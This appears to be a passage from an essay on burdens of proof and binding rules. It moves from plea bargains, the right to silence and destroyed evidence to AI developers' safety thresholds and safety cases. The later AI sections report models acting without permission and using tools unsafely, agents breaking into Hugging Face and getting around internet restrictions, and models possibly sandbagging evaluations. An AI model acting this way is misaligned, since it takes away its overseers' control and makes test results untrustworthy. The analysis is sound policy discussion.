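| Average for a guilty defendant | | | 6 years | 6 years |
| Average for an innocent defendant | | | 0.92 years | 0.3 years |

A guilty defendant expects six years under either scheme, so both deter him equally. But innocent defendants expect much less punishment under the all-or-nothing scheme, because it punishes only on the evidence they are least likely to face. The court can then offer six years to anyone who pleads guilty, which guilty defendants are willing to accept and innocent ones turn down for a trial. Siegel and Strulovici prove that the best system always has this form for people who go to trial, with no punishment when the evidence falls below some threshold and the maximum when it is above. Without plea bargains, the best sentence after an acquittal would be above zero.

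The system depends uncomfortably on the court's commitment to convict on strong evidence. If every guilty defendant pleads guilty, everyone on trial is innocent, and the court must still convict the 3 per cent who face strong evidence. A jury that understood this would acquit them all, and then no guilty defendant would accept the plea. Siegel and Strulovici suggest that some familiar practices, such as having jurors decide on guilt without knowing the sentence, may help courts keep to the rule. They also suggest that the threshold should vary from crime to crime, although the standard of reasonable doubt is officially the same for all crimes.

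Their case for two verdicts rests on the strong assumptions that changing the sentences doesn't change the evidence and that a defendant knows nothing relevant except whether he is guilty. In practice, an innocent defendant may know that the evidence looks bad for him. If he puts his chance of conviction at 70 per cent, he expects seven years at trial and does better to accept an offer of six. Guilty defendants may overestimate their chances of acquittal and reject the offer. Galasso and Virag (2026), in *Evidence, Beliefs, and the Design of Judicial Mechanisms*, find that overconfident litigants make even an optimally designed court perform worse, and their calibration suggests that the effect is large.

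### How judges and jurors apply the standards

These arguments all assume that changing the written standard changes decisions, but the evidence for this is mixed. McCauliff surveyed about 170 American federal judges in the early 1980s. On average, they put proof beyond reasonable doubt at about 90 per cent, clear and convincing evidence at about 75 per cent, and a preponderance at about 55 per cent. By the error-cost formula, the 90 per cent figure implies that a false conviction is about nine times as bad as a false acquittal, which is close to Blackstone's ratio. The 55 per cent figure is slightly above the official 50 per cent, which fits Kaplow's suggestion that people see a range of close cases as ties and decide them all for the defendant.

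Judges who can put a number on a standard may still not follow it, and jurors may not understand how the standards differ. In 1985, Kagehiro and Stanton gave mock jurors the usual legal definitions of the three standards and found that a stricter standard did not make verdicts for the plaintiff less common. When they defined the standards as 51, 71 and 91 per cent certainty, stricter standards did reduce verdicts for the plaintiff. Mock jurors have less at stake than real ones, but the result suggests that the wording of a standard can keep jurors from understanding it.

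Judges and juries sometimes reach different results on the same evidence. Kalven and Zeisel's *The American Jury* (1966) asked judges in 3,576 criminal trials how they would have decided. Judge and jury agreed in about 75 per cent of cases. In 17 per cent the jury acquitted a defendant whom the judge would have convicted, and the reverse happened in only 2 per cent. Most of the remaining juries could not agree on a verdict. Juries may have demanded stronger proof than the judges would have, but they may also have believed different witnesses or disliked a particular law, so the figures don't show what threshold they used.

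If jurors were too eager to convict, a lawmaker could in theory correct for it with the voting rule. Kattwinkel and Winter (2024), in *Optimal Decision Mechanisms for Committees*, prove that the best rule would then convict only if neither too few nor too many jurors vote guilty, which resembles a procedure in ancient Jewish law. A juror tempted to vote guilty despite his doubts would risk freeing the defendant if nearly everyone else votes guilty. But the court would have to acquit when all the jurors vote guilty, even though the case against the defendant looks strongest then.

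## What courts may infer from silence

A burden of proof determines who loses when the evidence is insufficient, but not what a court should infer when a party could have given evidence and didn't. The unravelling argument implies that the court should assume the worst, after allowing for the chance that the party had no evidence to give. American criminal law forbids this inference. It commits the jury to ignoring a defendant's silence, even if the jury would otherwise take it as a sign of guilt.

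### The American and English rules

The Fifth Amendment to the US Constitution protects people from having to testify against themselves in criminal cases. Since the US Supreme Court's decision in *Griffin v. California* (1965), neither the prosecutor nor the judge may tell a jury that a defendant's failure to testify is evidence of guilt. *The Extraordinary Trajectory of Griffin* (2017) points out that a defendant's right to stay off the witness stand was already undisputed. *Griffin* added the ban on *adverse inference*, meaning any conclusion drawn against the defendant from his silence. The Court regarded the inference as a penalty for using a constitutional right, a reason that had little to do with accuracy.

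*The Right to Silence Helps the Innocent* (Seidmann and Stein, 2000) describes the ban's limits in detail. The ban covers silence after the police have read a suspect his rights and, since a 1999 case, silence at sentencing hearings. But courts may draw adverse inferences in civil and disciplinary cases, and from a suspect's silence before his arrest. A defendant who chooses to testify must answer the prosecutor's questions about his account. The justices who dissented in the 1999 case thought *Griffin* itself was a mistake.

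England, by contrast, allows inferences from silence under the Criminal Justice and Public Order Act 1994. If a defendant relies at trial on a fact that he could reasonably have mentioned when the police questioned him, the jury may count the delay against him. It may also draw an inference if he doesn't testify. The police now warn suspects that "it may harm your defence" to leave out such a fact. *Right of Silence*, which Bucke, Street and Brown wrote for the British government, reviews Court of Appeal decisions that a lawyer's advice to stay silent is not automatically an excuse. However, a court cannot convict on an inference from silence alone.

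The English rule targets a defendant who stays silent until he learns the prosecution's evidence and then offers a story to fit it. It works somewhat like a pre-analysis plan, since an account carries more weight if the suspect gave it before he knew what evidence it had to match.

### Suspects who can only withhold

Hart and colleagues favor the English approach. Since commitment adds nothing in their model, a court following the best binding rule would draw the same conclusions from silence as a court with discretion. They conclude that the law should allow adverse inferences and certainly should not commit to forbidding them. They suggest that the law could increase the advantage of telling the whole truth instead of protecting silence, which is one way to read the English warning.

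In their model, senders can hide evidence but cannot invent it. Suppose that 60 of 100 suspects are guilty and that a court convicts when it is at least 90 per cent sure of guilt. The only evidence is the location history on each suspect's phone, which only that suspect can unlock. The guilty suspects' phones place them at the scene. Of the 40 innocent suspects, 36 have phones that place them elsewhere, and 4 had their phones switched off.

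The 36 suspects show their records, and the other 64 show nothing. If the court may draw an inference from silence, it concludes that 60 of those 64 are guilty, or 94 per cent, and convicts them all. If it must treat silence as meaningless, it remains only 60 per cent sure that each is guilty and acquits them all. Protecting silence therefore saves 4 innocent suspects and frees 60 guilty ones, or 15 for each innocent suspect saved. This exceeds the court's own limit of nine false acquittals for each false conviction prevented.

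The rule doesn't change what any suspect does here, because guilty suspects have nothing helpful to show and innocent ones with a good record show it either way.

### Suspects who can lie

Real suspects can also tell the police a false story. Seidmann and Stein argue that a right to silence therefore helps the innocent, contrary to the usual view, which goes back to the English philosopher Jeremy Bentham, that only the guilty benefit. If silence counts against a guilty suspect, he will lie to imitate an innocent one. Jurors know this, so they become more skeptical of any story that nobody can confirm, even a true one. A guilty suspect who can safely stay silent may prefer that to a lie that a witness could expose. The stories jurors hear then come from innocent people, so jurors can believe them.

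Their numerical example can be told as a story about a burglary. A neighbor met each suspect once. A guilty suspect was leaving the burgled house, while an innocent one was delivering a parcel, reading a meter or visiting a friend. The neighbor never lies and often clears an innocent suspect, but he always confuses the burglar with one kind of innocent visitor. Out of 24 times, he confuses the burglar with the courier 10 times, the meter reader 7 times and the person visiting a friend 7 times. Suspects have to answer the police before they know what he will report.

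Suppose that out of 32 suspects, 24 are guilty, 2 are couriers, 3 are meter readers and 3 are friends. The jury again convicts when it is at least 90 per cent sure of guilt, though at exactly 90 per cent it is also willing to acquit.

If the jury may draw adverse inferences, silence amounts to a confession, so every guilty suspect lies. Claiming to be the courier is the safest lie, because the neighbor is most likely to back it up. But if every guilty suspect told it, a courier's story that matched the neighbor's report would come from a burglar 92 per cent of the time, and the jury would convict. In equilibrium, three-quarters of the guilty claim to be couriers and the rest tell other lies. The jury is then exactly 90 per cent sure of guilt when it hears a matching courier's story, and it convicts 3 times out of 10. A real courier faces the same risk if the neighbor fails to clear him, so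 a real courier's overall chance of being wrongly convicted is 1 in 8.

If the law protects silence, the guilty say nothing. The jury must judge them on the neighbor's report alone and ignore the fact that only guilty suspects are silent. When the neighbor reports that he saw either the burglar or the courier, the jury is 92 per cent sure and convicts. When he mentions the meter reader or the friend instead, it is only 89 per cent sure and acquits. A guilty suspect who stays silent is therefore acquitted 14 times in 24. With his best lie, claiming to be the courier, he would be acquitted only 10 times in 24.

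| Out of 32 suspects | Adverse inference allowed | Silence protected |
|---|---|---|
| What guilty suspects do | Lie | Stay silent |
| Guilty suspects acquitted | 7 | 14 |
| Innocent suspects convicted, on average | 0.25 | 0 |

Innocent defendants benefit from the right to silence without ever using it, as Seidmann and Stein claim. This depends on the jury being committed not to treat silence as evidence of guilt, because a jury free to follow its own reasoning would convict everyone who stayed silent, and the guilty would go back to lying.

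But the right to silence frees seven more guilty suspects to save a quarter of an innocent one, or 28 for each innocent suspect saved, while the jury's standard of proof implies that at most nine are worth freeing. The theorem of Ben-Porath and colleagues for yes-or-no decisions applies whatever the numbers and whether or not senders can lie. It implies that if suspects care only about acquittal, no binding rule about silence can beat the best equilibrium under discretion, judged by the weights the standard of proof gives to false convictions and false acquittals. Seidmann and Stein are more cautious about the overall gain to society than about the gain to the innocent, and say only that the right *may* increase social welfare. Someone who thinks a false conviction is more than 28 times as bad as a false acquittal would favor the right in this example, but should probably also want a standard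 of proof above 90 per cent.

The right also protects innocent suspects in only a narrow range of cases. In the example, it does so only when the probability of guilt before anyone speaks is between about 69 and 77 per cent. Below that range, a jury believes any story that the neighbor doesn't contradict, so innocent suspects are safe without the right and only guilty ones gain from it. Above it, a jury would convict a silent suspect whatever the neighbor reported, so guilty suspects don't use the right.

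Seidmann and Stein argue that a penalty for lying would stop the guilty from imitating the innocent only if it were heavier than the punishment for the crime itself, since a suspect who lies successfully escapes both.

Other models disagree about how much the right matters. Seidmann (2005), in *The Effects of a Right to Silence*, again finds that it can reduce wrongful convictions. Leshem finds that it can also benefit the innocent more directly, by giving them a safer choice than speaking. This is plausible if witnesses make mistakes, because an honest suspect may then look like a liar. But in *The Miranda Right to Silence in Criminal Trial* (2005), guilty defendants use the right only if they are certain that the court will respect it, and otherwise they claim to be innocent like everyone else. Lang finds no effect on convictions.

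### England after 1994

The English reform offers a rough test. Politicians had argued that hardened criminals were exploiting the old rule. The Home Secretary, Michael Howard, told Parliament that suspects with five or more convictions were over three times as likely to refuse to answer questions as those with none (Hansard, 1994). This figure doesn't help to decide between the two sides, because Seidmann and Stein would also expect guilty suspects to use the right more. The two sides disagree about what those suspects would do without the right.

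Government researchers had recorded how 1,785 suspects behaved in interviews at eight police stations before the change. Bucke and colleagues compared them with 1,227 suspects at the same stations afterwards. The share who refused to answer any questions fell from 10 to 6 per cent, and the share who refused to answer some fell from 13 to 10 per cent. Early figures in Hansard (1996) show the share who answered everything rising from 75 per cent in 1993–94 to 84 per cent in 1995–96. The share who confessed did not change.

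Seidmann and Stein see this as support for their argument, because suspects who gave up silence seem to have switched to denials rather than confessions. Some police officers complained of more "flannel", or evasive talk. But the researchers couldn't tell which denials were false. Lawyers had typically advised their clients to say nothing before the reform, but more often advised them to give their account after it. Some of the suspects who began talking may therefore have been innocent people following different advice.

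Comparing two periods also cannot separate the effect of the new law from that of other changes. However, silence had been becoming more common in the early 1990s, probably because more suspects had lawyers, so the reform may have had a larger effect than the figures show.

The effects on charges and convictions are less clear. Some of Bucke and colleagues' interviewees thought that silence usually had only a marginal effect on the decision to prosecute, though it could tip a borderline case. Most of the lawyers agreed that fewer defendants were refusing to testify. According to a minister's summary in Hansard's *Right to Silence*, the study concluded that conviction rates did not appear to have changed.

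This is weak evidence against Seidmann and Stein's prediction that removing the right would lead to more convictions of both guilty and innocent people. Only about 7 suspects in 100 changed their behavior, so even if the reform had raised their chance of conviction by 20 percentage points, the overall rate would have risen by only 1.4 points. A simple comparison of two periods could easily miss a rise that small. A conviction rate also can't show whether the additional people convicted were guilty, which is the point in dispute.

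Evidence from elsewhere is no more decisive. In Singapore, confessions fell and denials rose after the government restricted the right to silence. In the United States, the Supreme Court's *Miranda* decision of 1966 required the police to tell suspects of that right. Two scholars reviewed the same early studies of its effects, and one estimated that confessions fell by 16 per cent, the other by no more than 4 per cent. Seidmann and Stein consider those data too unreliable to support any conclusion.

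### Evidence that jurors never see

Courts also keep jurors from seeing some evidence that is relevant and genuine. In American federal courts, a judge may exclude evidence if dangers such as unfairly prejudicing the jury substantially outweigh its value as proof. If jurors could weigh all evidence correctly and without effort, excluding evidence this way would only make their verdicts worse.

*Information Acquisition and the Exclusion of Evidence in Trials* (Persico, Lester and Visschers, 2012) assumes instead that jurors find evidence tiring to process. A judge can then exclude one piece of evidence to make them concentrate on another that proves more. Suppose a defendant accused of fraud is equally likely to be guilty or innocent. Jurors can go by his reputation, which takes no effort, and reach the right verdict 70 per cent of the time. If they study his accounts, they are right 90 per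 cent of the time, but they will do so only if it improves their accuracy by at least 25 percentage points.

When jurors have evidence of both the defendant's reputation and the accounts, studying the accounts would improve their accuracy by only 20 points, so they rely on reputation and are right 70 per cent of the time. If the judge excludes reputation, jurors who don't study the accounts have to guess. Studying them then improves accuracy by 40 points, so jurors do it and are right 90 per cent of the time. The judge has to keep to the exclusion, because jurors who expected to hear about reputation later would not study the accounts.

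The exclusion helps only because it changes how much effort the jurors make. If they found the accounts too tiring either way, it would leave them right half the time instead of 70 per cent of the time. This is a reason to let judges decide case by case, and Persico and colleagues' model gives judges broad powers to exclude evidence. The effect on jurors' effort also explains why this kind of exclusion is found only in common-law countries such as England and the United States, where juries have traditionally decided the facts.

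*Statistical evidence and the problem of robust litigation* gives a different reason to exclude evidence. When a litigant knows far more about the case than the evidence reveals, jurors have to interpret both the evidence and his decision to present it. If they misjudge his strategy, genuine evidence can mislead them, and excluding it can be better than relying on them to guess correctly.

### Destroyed records

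Courts are much harsher on a party that destroys evidence. In an English case of 1722, a chimney sweep's boy found a jewel and took it to a goldsmith, whose apprentice removed the stones and gave him back the empty setting. The judge told the jury to assume that the missing jewel was of the finest quality unless the goldsmith produced it and showed otherwise. But since 2015, American federal courts may presume that lost electronic records were unfavorable only if the party that lost them meant to deprive the other side of them.

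Courts have reason to be cautious because records also disappear by accident. Suppose customers sue 100 companies, of which 50 owe $1 million each and 50 owe nothing, and each company's emails show whether it owes the money. Ten companies of each kind lose their emails by accident. If the other 40 that owe money delete theirs, 60 companies have no emails, and 50 of them owe $1 million. If the court orders each of the 60 to pay the group's average, about $833,000, a company that owes $1 million saves about $167,000 by deleting its emails.

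If the court instead makes every company without emails pay $1 million, nobody gains by deleting them, but the ten blameless companies that lost theirs by accident also pay $1 million each. The American rule spares them by requiring proof of intent. But suppose the court finds proof of intent in only half of the deliberate cases, and makes those companies pay $1 million and the others without emails $750,000, the new average. A company that deletes its emails then expects to pay $875,000, so deletion is still profitable.

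To deter companies from deleting emails, the court must make those it catches pay more than the emails could have shown they owed. Suppose that when nobody deletes emails on purpose, half of the companies without them owe $1 million, and the court awards $500,000 against each. A company that owes $1 million and deletes its emails then has an even chance of paying $500,000 or the penalty, so the penalty must be at least $1.5 million for its expected payment to reach the $1 million it owes. The court must be bound in advance to impose this penalty, because once it catches a company, it knows that the company owed at most $1 million and might otherwise award no more than that.

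## AI developers' own thresholds for training and release

The leading AI developers have written their own rules for deciding when a new model is safe enough to train or release, and they largely judge for themselves whether they have complied. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, has a Preparedness Framework. Google DeepMind has a Frontier Safety Framework, whose thresholds it calls critical capability levels.

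Such rules are *if-then commitments*. The developer describes a dangerous ability before any model has it, and says which safeguards it will have in place if one does. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* has two levels, High and Critical. OpenAI says it will not release a model that reaches High until it has sufficiently reduced the risks. For a model that reaches Critical, it also requires safeguards during development, whether or not it plans a release. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* describes a Critical model in cybersecurity as one that can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them "without a person guiding each step".

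One threshold in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) concerns AI that speeds up AI research. Anthropic considers the threshold met if its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if it observes or expects "double the rate of progress" in AI capabilities and automated research is plausibly a large part of the reason. Doubling means making two years' progress in one, so if the effective scale of training normally grows 9-fold in a year, it would have to grow about 81-fold.

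To meet the threshold, progress must be twice as fast as both the rate Anthropic would expect without AI's help and the fastest sustained rate before AI helped much. Suppose a capabilities index rose by at most 10 points a year before AI helped much, would now rise by 6 without AI's help, and actually rises by 14. AI has more than doubled the pace, but the threshold is not met because 14 is less than twice 10.

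### Who can hold a developer to its rule

Within a developer, the researchers who test a model are the sender and the executives who approve it are the overseer. At Anthropic, the chief executive and a Responsible Scaling Officer decide whether a risk assessment is adequate. At OpenAI, a group of company leaders called the Safety Advisory Group recommends safeguards, and a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board has oversight. Between the developer and the public, the executives are the sender and the public is the overseer.

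Unlike a drug regulator, an AI developer's executives have to refuse their own company's product, and refusing costs the company revenue. The public therefore has more reason to want them bound by a rule fixed in advance, but it did not write the rule and cannot apply it.

The chief executive and the officer who apply Anthropic's policy can also propose revisions to it. The board approves revisions after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body of trustees, and they can take effect on the day Anthropic publishes them. An outside firm reviews about once a year whether Anthropic followed the policy's procedures, but not whether its decisions were right.

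Employees may be better placed to notice a breach. Anthropic promises to show its full risk reports to at least 200 of them, and they can report violations anonymously. It must also have an outsider review any report that covers a model past the AI research threshold and leaves out important information. The reviewer can publish its disagreements but cannot stop a release.

OpenAI has likewise agreed to give four outside organizations access to its models and internal systems (ITPro, *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*). One is METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems and also assesses Anthropic. Without such access, outsiders can struggle to establish even who applies a developer's thresholds. In August 2026, for example, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team, but OpenAI replied that the team still existed (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI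 preparedness team*).

California has sued OpenAI over what the state's attorney general calls a loss of control, and Florida's attorney general has asked a court to stop the company from training new models without independent oversight. A court order would bind OpenAI more tightly than its own thresholds, which the company can rewrite.

### The pledge to pause

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) describes the policy as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm unless safeguards keep the risks below acceptable levels. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), which took effect on February 24, dropped that pledge. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, call the new version the most significant update to the policy so far.

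Anthropic explains the change as a response to a collective action problem. It says that if one developer pauses while others continue, the developers with the weakest protections set the pace, and the one that paused loses its ability to do safety research. The company adds that this situation has not yet arisen but looks likely enough to prepare for.

The argument is stronger for some risks than for others. Suppose two developers each have a model that would give terrorists the same help with a weapon. If one developer pauses, the terrorists can use the other's model, so the pause achieves little. Now suppose each model has an independent 10 per cent chance of escaping its developer's control and causing a catastrophe. The total risk is 19 per cent if both developers continue and 10 per cent if one stops, so a pause by one developer removes nearly half the risk, unless the loss of its safety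 research makes the other model more dangerous.

Anthropic now separates what it plans to do regardless of its competitors from what it recommends for the whole industry. It also makes some promises that depend on what competitors do. In those promises, a "highly capable" model is one past the AI research threshold.

| What Anthropic must have strong or clear evidence of | What it then promises |
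|---|---|
| It has or will soon have a highly capable model, and no competitor soon will | To delay as needed until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained, as long as it believes it has a significant lead |
| Every competitor that has or will soon have such a model can argue strongly that the risk is contained | To match or exceed their overall safety, delaying if necessary |
| A competitor has a much better safeguard that Anthropic could adopt at similar cost | To make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily to delay |

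Neither promise to delay applies if a rival has a similar model and no outsider knows how safe it is, which is probably the most common situation. Anthropic concedes that it will often lack the information to tell which case it is in. It says it would strongly consider pausing in cases the table does not cover, but it does not commit to doing so. Under the old rule, Anthropic had to stop unless it had adequate safeguards. Now it has promised to stop only if it has good evidence about its competitors, so it is free to continue when it is uncertain about them.

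OpenAI had made a similar exception earlier, saying in April 2025 that it might "adjust" its requirements if a competitor released a high-risk system without comparable protections, according to the news report *OpenAI may ‘adjust’ its safeguards if rivals release ‘high-risk’ AI* (2025). Such clauses protect a careful developer from falling behind a careless one, but they also mean that one careless release can weaken the rules at several companies.

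Holden Karnofsky, who led the work on Anthropic's new policy, defends it in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*. He points out that Anthropic could always revise the policy, and that earlier versions warned it might do so if other developers did not make similar commitments. But he accepts that people easily got the impression that Anthropic was "binding ourselves to the mast", and that the company is responsible for that.

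One critic, in the comments on *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, says that this impression came from Anthropic's own staff, who told him in almost every conversation on the subject that the policy was an explicit commitment and that he should hold the company to it. In Zvi Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, the policy advocate Nathan Calvin lists the dropped pledge among his reasons to doubt the company. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, replied with a list of costly choices the company had made for safety, such as delaying its model Mythos.

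The timing supports the critics to some extent. On February 10, two weeks before the rewrite, Anthropic (2026) announced that its latest model had not crossed the AI research threshold then in force, but that this was becoming harder to rule out with confidence. The company therefore loosened its rule when the rule was close to applying. However, Karnofsky says he had been pushing for the change for about a year, so the February result cannot have started it. The old pledge had some force, since dropping it took a long internal effort and lost Anthropic some trust, but it was not a commitment in the sense used in the models, because Anthropic could release itself from it.

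### When tests cannot settle the question

An if-then commitment also needs a default for cases where nobody can tell whether a model has the dangerous ability. On August 7, 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that its unreleased model Astra had Critical cyber capabilities. By August 18, according to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), the preliminary evidence had made it more urgent to strengthen safeguards throughout training. On September 1, after more tests, OpenAI classified Astra as Critical.

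If OpenAI had treated the model as safe until someone proved otherwise, it could have waited until September to act. Treating a model as dangerous unless the evidence shows otherwise puts the burden of proof on the people who want to go ahead. The error-cost formula for courts gives a rough idea of when this makes sense. If missing a dangerous ability is 20 times as harmful as applying unnecessary safeguards, the developer should apply safeguards whenever the chance that the model has the ability is above 1/21, or about 5 per cent.

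A developer may need a lot of evidence to bring the chance that a model has an ability below 5 per cent. Suppose the chance is 50 per cent before testing, and a model without the ability always fails the test. If a model with the ability fails only 10 per cent of the time, two independent failures reduce the chance that the model has it to about 1 per cent. But if a model with the ability fails half the time, the chance is still about 6 per cent after four independent failures, and the developer needs a fifth.

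The default also changes what researchers gain from testing. Researchers who want to release a model have reason to run few tests if it counts as safe until a test shows otherwise. If they must show that it is safe, they need test results, but they may be tempted to test half-heartedly, because the model looks safe when it fails at a dangerous task. In 2024 Anthropic admitted that some of its evaluations had lacked basic techniques for bringing out a model's abilities, such as letting it reason step by step. A model may also underperform on purpose. An overseer who puts the burden of proof on the developer therefore has to check how hard the testers tried to bring out the model's abilities.

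In November Anthropic went further and based its own classification on a forecast. Before its shares went on sale, it told investors in a prospectus that it might "imminently meet" its AI research threshold. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, reports that on November 10 Anthropic amended the prospectus to say it had met the threshold, based on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models. A day earlier, it had written, with some uncertainty, that its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold.

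Both statements can be true, because the policy covers progress that Anthropic expects as well as what it observes. But they leave it unclear which duties have begun. The requirement for outside review applies to reports on models that have crossed the threshold, and Anthropic says its newest model has not. The forecast had some outside support. According to Marketplace's *What happens if AI becomes its own successor?* (2026), METR found that Anthropic's models had improved on certain tasks about twice as fast in 2026 as in earlier years, and estimated that AI's growing role in research could explain about 80 per cent of the acceleration.

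A developer can still release a model it has classed as dangerous. CNA's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 'Critical' cybersecurity rating* reports that on November 5 OpenAI gave a small group of vetted customers access to GPT-6 Cyber, a model built to find and exploit security flaws, which it had rated Critical. The decision to release such a model depends on whether the safeguards are good enough, and the rules for judging that are much less exact than the rules for classing the model. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a forum post on the 2025 version of OpenAI's framework, criticizes it for leaving very unclear how much assurance would be enough. Anthropic asks for a "strong argument" and lets its executives decide what counts as one.

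### Why OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI confirmed on September 28 that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, an improved model, in October as planned. Its head of safety systems, Saachi Jain, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for staying within its authorized scope and telling users what it had done, The Business Times' *OpenAI shelves release of new AI model that can evade human oversight* reports. The model sometimes carried on with a task without asking permission, or used outside tools when that could be unsafe.

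Jain's mention of a bar suggests that OpenAI applied an existing rule. *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'* (Kanchwala, 2026) reports that GPT-6.1 Astra did worse than its predecessor on two tests, so the company had also run comparable tests before. A rule that a new model must behave at least as well as the old one would have led to the same decision.

However, the remarks quoted in the news include no such rule and no passing score. The High and Critical levels do not settle the matter, because they measure what a model can do, not whether it follows its instructions. Jain also described a trade-off, which suggests that no rule had already decided the case. GPT-6.1 Astra was better than its predecessor at finishing difficult tasks, and Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch* reports her view that it is hard to keep a model within its limits while still letting it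 push through obstacles.

OpenAI most likely chose the tests in advance and judged the results when they arrived. It may have had an internal cutoff, but when outsiders first hear about a rule along with the verdict, they can't check that it was set before the results were known. In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published the same day, OpenAI called for structured safety documentation before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues, and said it was still working on a framework for this. In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) described a safety review before a model moves from research to internal use and again before release, and gave GPT-6.1 Astra as an example of a model held back to meet the company's standards.

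A mechanical rule against any decline in test scores might have worked badly, because it would hold back most models that are no worse than the ones they replace. If two models behave equally well and scores vary by chance, the newer one will score lower on at least one of two independent tests three times out of four. OpenAI would therefore need to allow some decline and decide how much.

The decision shows that executives with discretion sometimes refuse to release a product they had planned to sell, but they made it under unusual pressure. In July, OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models, during a cybersecurity test. A week before the announcement, the company had stopped training its most powerful models after an agent got around its internet restrictions, though Digital Trends' *OpenAI cancels its next AI model because it couldn’t be trusted* reports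 that OpenAI calls the two decisions separate. A Senate subcommittee was also about to hold a hearing on rogue agents. Under less pressure, the same executives might accept similar test results, and no published rule would prevent them from doing so.

### Fixed tests or judgment

Anthropic bases its case for discretion on its experience with fixed rules. Its first policy named the tests in advance and required them every three months. In 2024 it replaced the named tests with a general requirement to show that a model is far enough from each threshold. It argued that predefined tests can miss new risks or be too cautious, and that its best tests changed too often for the board to approve in advance. It also extended the testing interval to six months, because it found that teams were running tests when they could have been improving the tests. Karnofsky likewise writes that some of the old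 requirements were distorting the company's safety work.

The definition of a threshold can go out of date. Anthropic revised its AI research threshold in April 2026 and again in July, and says the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize". Evidence can also come from a source that no rule anticipated. After the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI concluded that it should not rely on isolation alone to contain its most capable models, and it now monitors every internal use in which a model has access to tools.

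Supporters of firm rules answer that a promise is useful only if others can see when a developer breaks it. Anthropic's record supports them. In 2024 it reported finishing one round of tests three days late, which it could do only because its policy set a date. A requirement to make a strong argument provides no such clear test. Anthropic admits that developers may disagree widely about what counts as good risk assessment, and says that outside bodies should ideally judge all developers' arguments. It also credits its earlier policy with forcing difficult work to get done and hopes that published goals will do the same, though it says these are not hard commitments.

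A firm rule can also be set at the wrong level. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, a reply to Amodei, Mowshowitz calls even the standard that Anthropic presents as an example to the industry "woefully inadequate". If he is right, holding developers to their present thresholds would not be enough.

Some rules don't depend on a test that could become outdated. On November 30 Amodei announced that Anthropic would wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to improve future ones, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*. An outside assessor with access to the company's records could check compliance without judging how dangerous the model is. But Amodei recommends 60 to 90 days, and Anthropic can change the number. He also said that the company had delayed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks,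 to January, and would wait longer if its safety work was not satisfactory by then, which is left to the company's discretion. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei proposes legislation alongside these voluntary steps and writes that the risk of losing control depends partly on whether developers are "willing (or required)" to hold a model back.

Hours after Amodei set out his proposals, OpenAI's leaders called for common standards. Every developer would have to prove that it has adequate safeguards before its models pass a set level of capability, as InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) reports. Shared limits would answer Anthropic's objection to pausing alone, which is that careful developers would fall behind. But OpenAI leaves open who would enforce the standards.

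It proposes to set the levels mainly by *perplexity*, a measure of how well a model predicts text. A model with a perplexity of 8 is roughly as uncertain about what comes next as if it were choosing among eight equally likely options. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, accepts that the figures are hard to compare between companies and do not reflect gains from techniques such as step-by-step reasoning. A developer could therefore make a model much more capable without reaching the next limit. OpenAI calculates its published figures with internal code, so outsiders cannot verify them.

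## Safety cases and laws that put the burden on AI developers

A developer that sets its own thresholds can also change them, so researchers and lawmakers have looked for ways to make developers justify themselves to outsiders. One is the *safety case*, which *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. The developer must explain why its test results mean the system is safe, not just report them, which gives a reviewer specific steps in the reasoning to check.

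### An argument that a model cannot help hackers

Goemans and colleagues, some of them at the UK government's AI Safety Institute (now the AI Security Institute), drafted such an argument for cyberattacks in *Safety case template for frontier AI* (2024). The main claim is that a model has no ability that would pose an unacceptable cyber risk. They break this into narrower claims until evidence can support each one. The developer lists the ways someone could use the model to cause harm, chooses test tasks to stand in for each, specifies how to run the tests, and connects the results to the main claim.

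Suppose the worry is that an unskilled criminal could use the model to break into a company's network. The argument would then look roughly like this:

| Claim | Evidence | How a reviewer could refute it |
|---|---|---|
| The developer has considered every serious kind of attack | Expert advice, records of past attacks | Name a plausible attack that the developer left out |
| A model that could help with the attack would succeed at the test tasks | Comparison of the tasks with real attacks | Find a model that fails the tasks but helps a real attacker |
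| The testers would have brought out the ability if the model had it | Records of the prompts, tools and time they used | Get the model to succeed with better methods |
| The model failed the tasks | Test results | Repeat the tests |

The main claim is in doubt if any of these four fails. A reviewer who is 95 per cent sure of each one, and whose doubts are independent, should be only about 81 per cent sure of all four. The template doesn't set how sure she must be before she accepts. Under the error-cost formula for courts, she should be at least 98 per cent sure if a wrong approval is 50 times as harmful as a wrong refusal.

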